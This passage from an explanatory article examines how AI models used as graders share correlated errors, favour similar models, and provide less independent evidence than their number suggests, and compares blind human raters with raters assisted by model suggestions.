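If both models give the right option an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options, their expected agreement is 0.65. If they actually agree 79% of the time, their CAPA is 0.39. A CAPA of 0 would mean that they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 would mean that they always agree.

The researchers then had nine models grade written answers from other models without an answer key. Graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity, measured by CAPA. More accurate models also tend to resemble good graders, but the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although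 the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

Kim and colleagues found a related distortion when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked mistakes they shared with it as correct, and it underrated more accurate models because it marked wrong their correct answers to questions it had missed.

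Similarity also limits what one model can learn from another's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes at the start. Across 130 models, however, more capable ones made more similar mistakes. These are correlations, and the researchers note that proving a causal effect would require making models less similar without making them less capable.

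Later work found similar overlap in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for graders. They then used the formula for the effective number of opinions to calculate how many independent graders each panel was worth.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one grader | Error correlation | Independent graders it is worth | Accuracy of the majority |
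|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

Three leading models from three companies provided only as much separate evidence as 1.4 independent graders, though their majority vote was the most accurate. This effective number of graders doesn't measure accuracy, so a developer shouldn't choose weak graders just because their mistakes differ. But on 300 pairs from a second dataset, about safety, the same three models were right 71% of the time individually and only 68% by majority vote. The mixed panel did slightly better than that majority vote, at 71%.

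*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders, and its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent graders would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

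Across three such datasets, ten human labels for each item were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the models' shared "errors" may reflect a reading that differed from most people's. This difference would still be a problem for a developer who wanted to replace human raters with the models.

Counting every vote as separate evidence can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of the comparisons Hossain and colleagues simulated, a test that treated each vote as independent found a significant difference, but a test that treated each pair of answers as one observation did not.

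### The case for assisted rating

People working alone give independent labels, but those labels may often be wrong on hard material. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters misjudged a quarter of the sentences in the first round. Training on such labels would penalise many accurate answers and reward many false ones.

Suppose blind raters are right 60% of the time on some difficult questions, and a model is right 90%. As before, five people rate each question, and those who see the model's answer copy it half the time.

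| | Majority of blind raters | Majority of assisted raters |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 68% | 86% |
| Model's mistakes that the labels correct | 68% | 16% |
| Model's right answers that the labels reject | 32% | 6% |

Raters who see the model's suggestions produce much more accurate labels than raters who work blind, and a developer training a weaker model might well prefer those labels. But they have a serious weakness when used to improve the model that made the suggestions, because the assisted raters confirm 84% of its mistakes. Blind raters correct most of those mistakes but reject almost a third of the model's right answers. Both sets of labels are less accurate than the model's own answers, so the developer would do better to find more skilled raters or give raters evidence they can check.

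Results from real training also support assisted rating. An 8-billion-parameter reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on their partly assisted labels beat all earlier open reward models on seven tests. One of those tests was RewardBench 2, which Kohli avoided because models such as GPT-4o and Claude had supplied some of its answer key. High scores on such a test may partly reflect mistakes that the reward model shares with those models.

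People can also get a model's help after they have recorded their own answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a multilingual project in which annotators looked for clues about a speaker, such as whether the person was vegetarian. They saw the model's labels only after making their own judgments, and an expert later reviewed the disagreements. The model had found some examples that people had overlooked, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

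Under this arrangement, the developer can keep the blind labels for testing models and train on the corrected ones. It costs more than asking people to approve suggestions, and the expert still doesn't see the cases where the annotator and the model made the same mistake.
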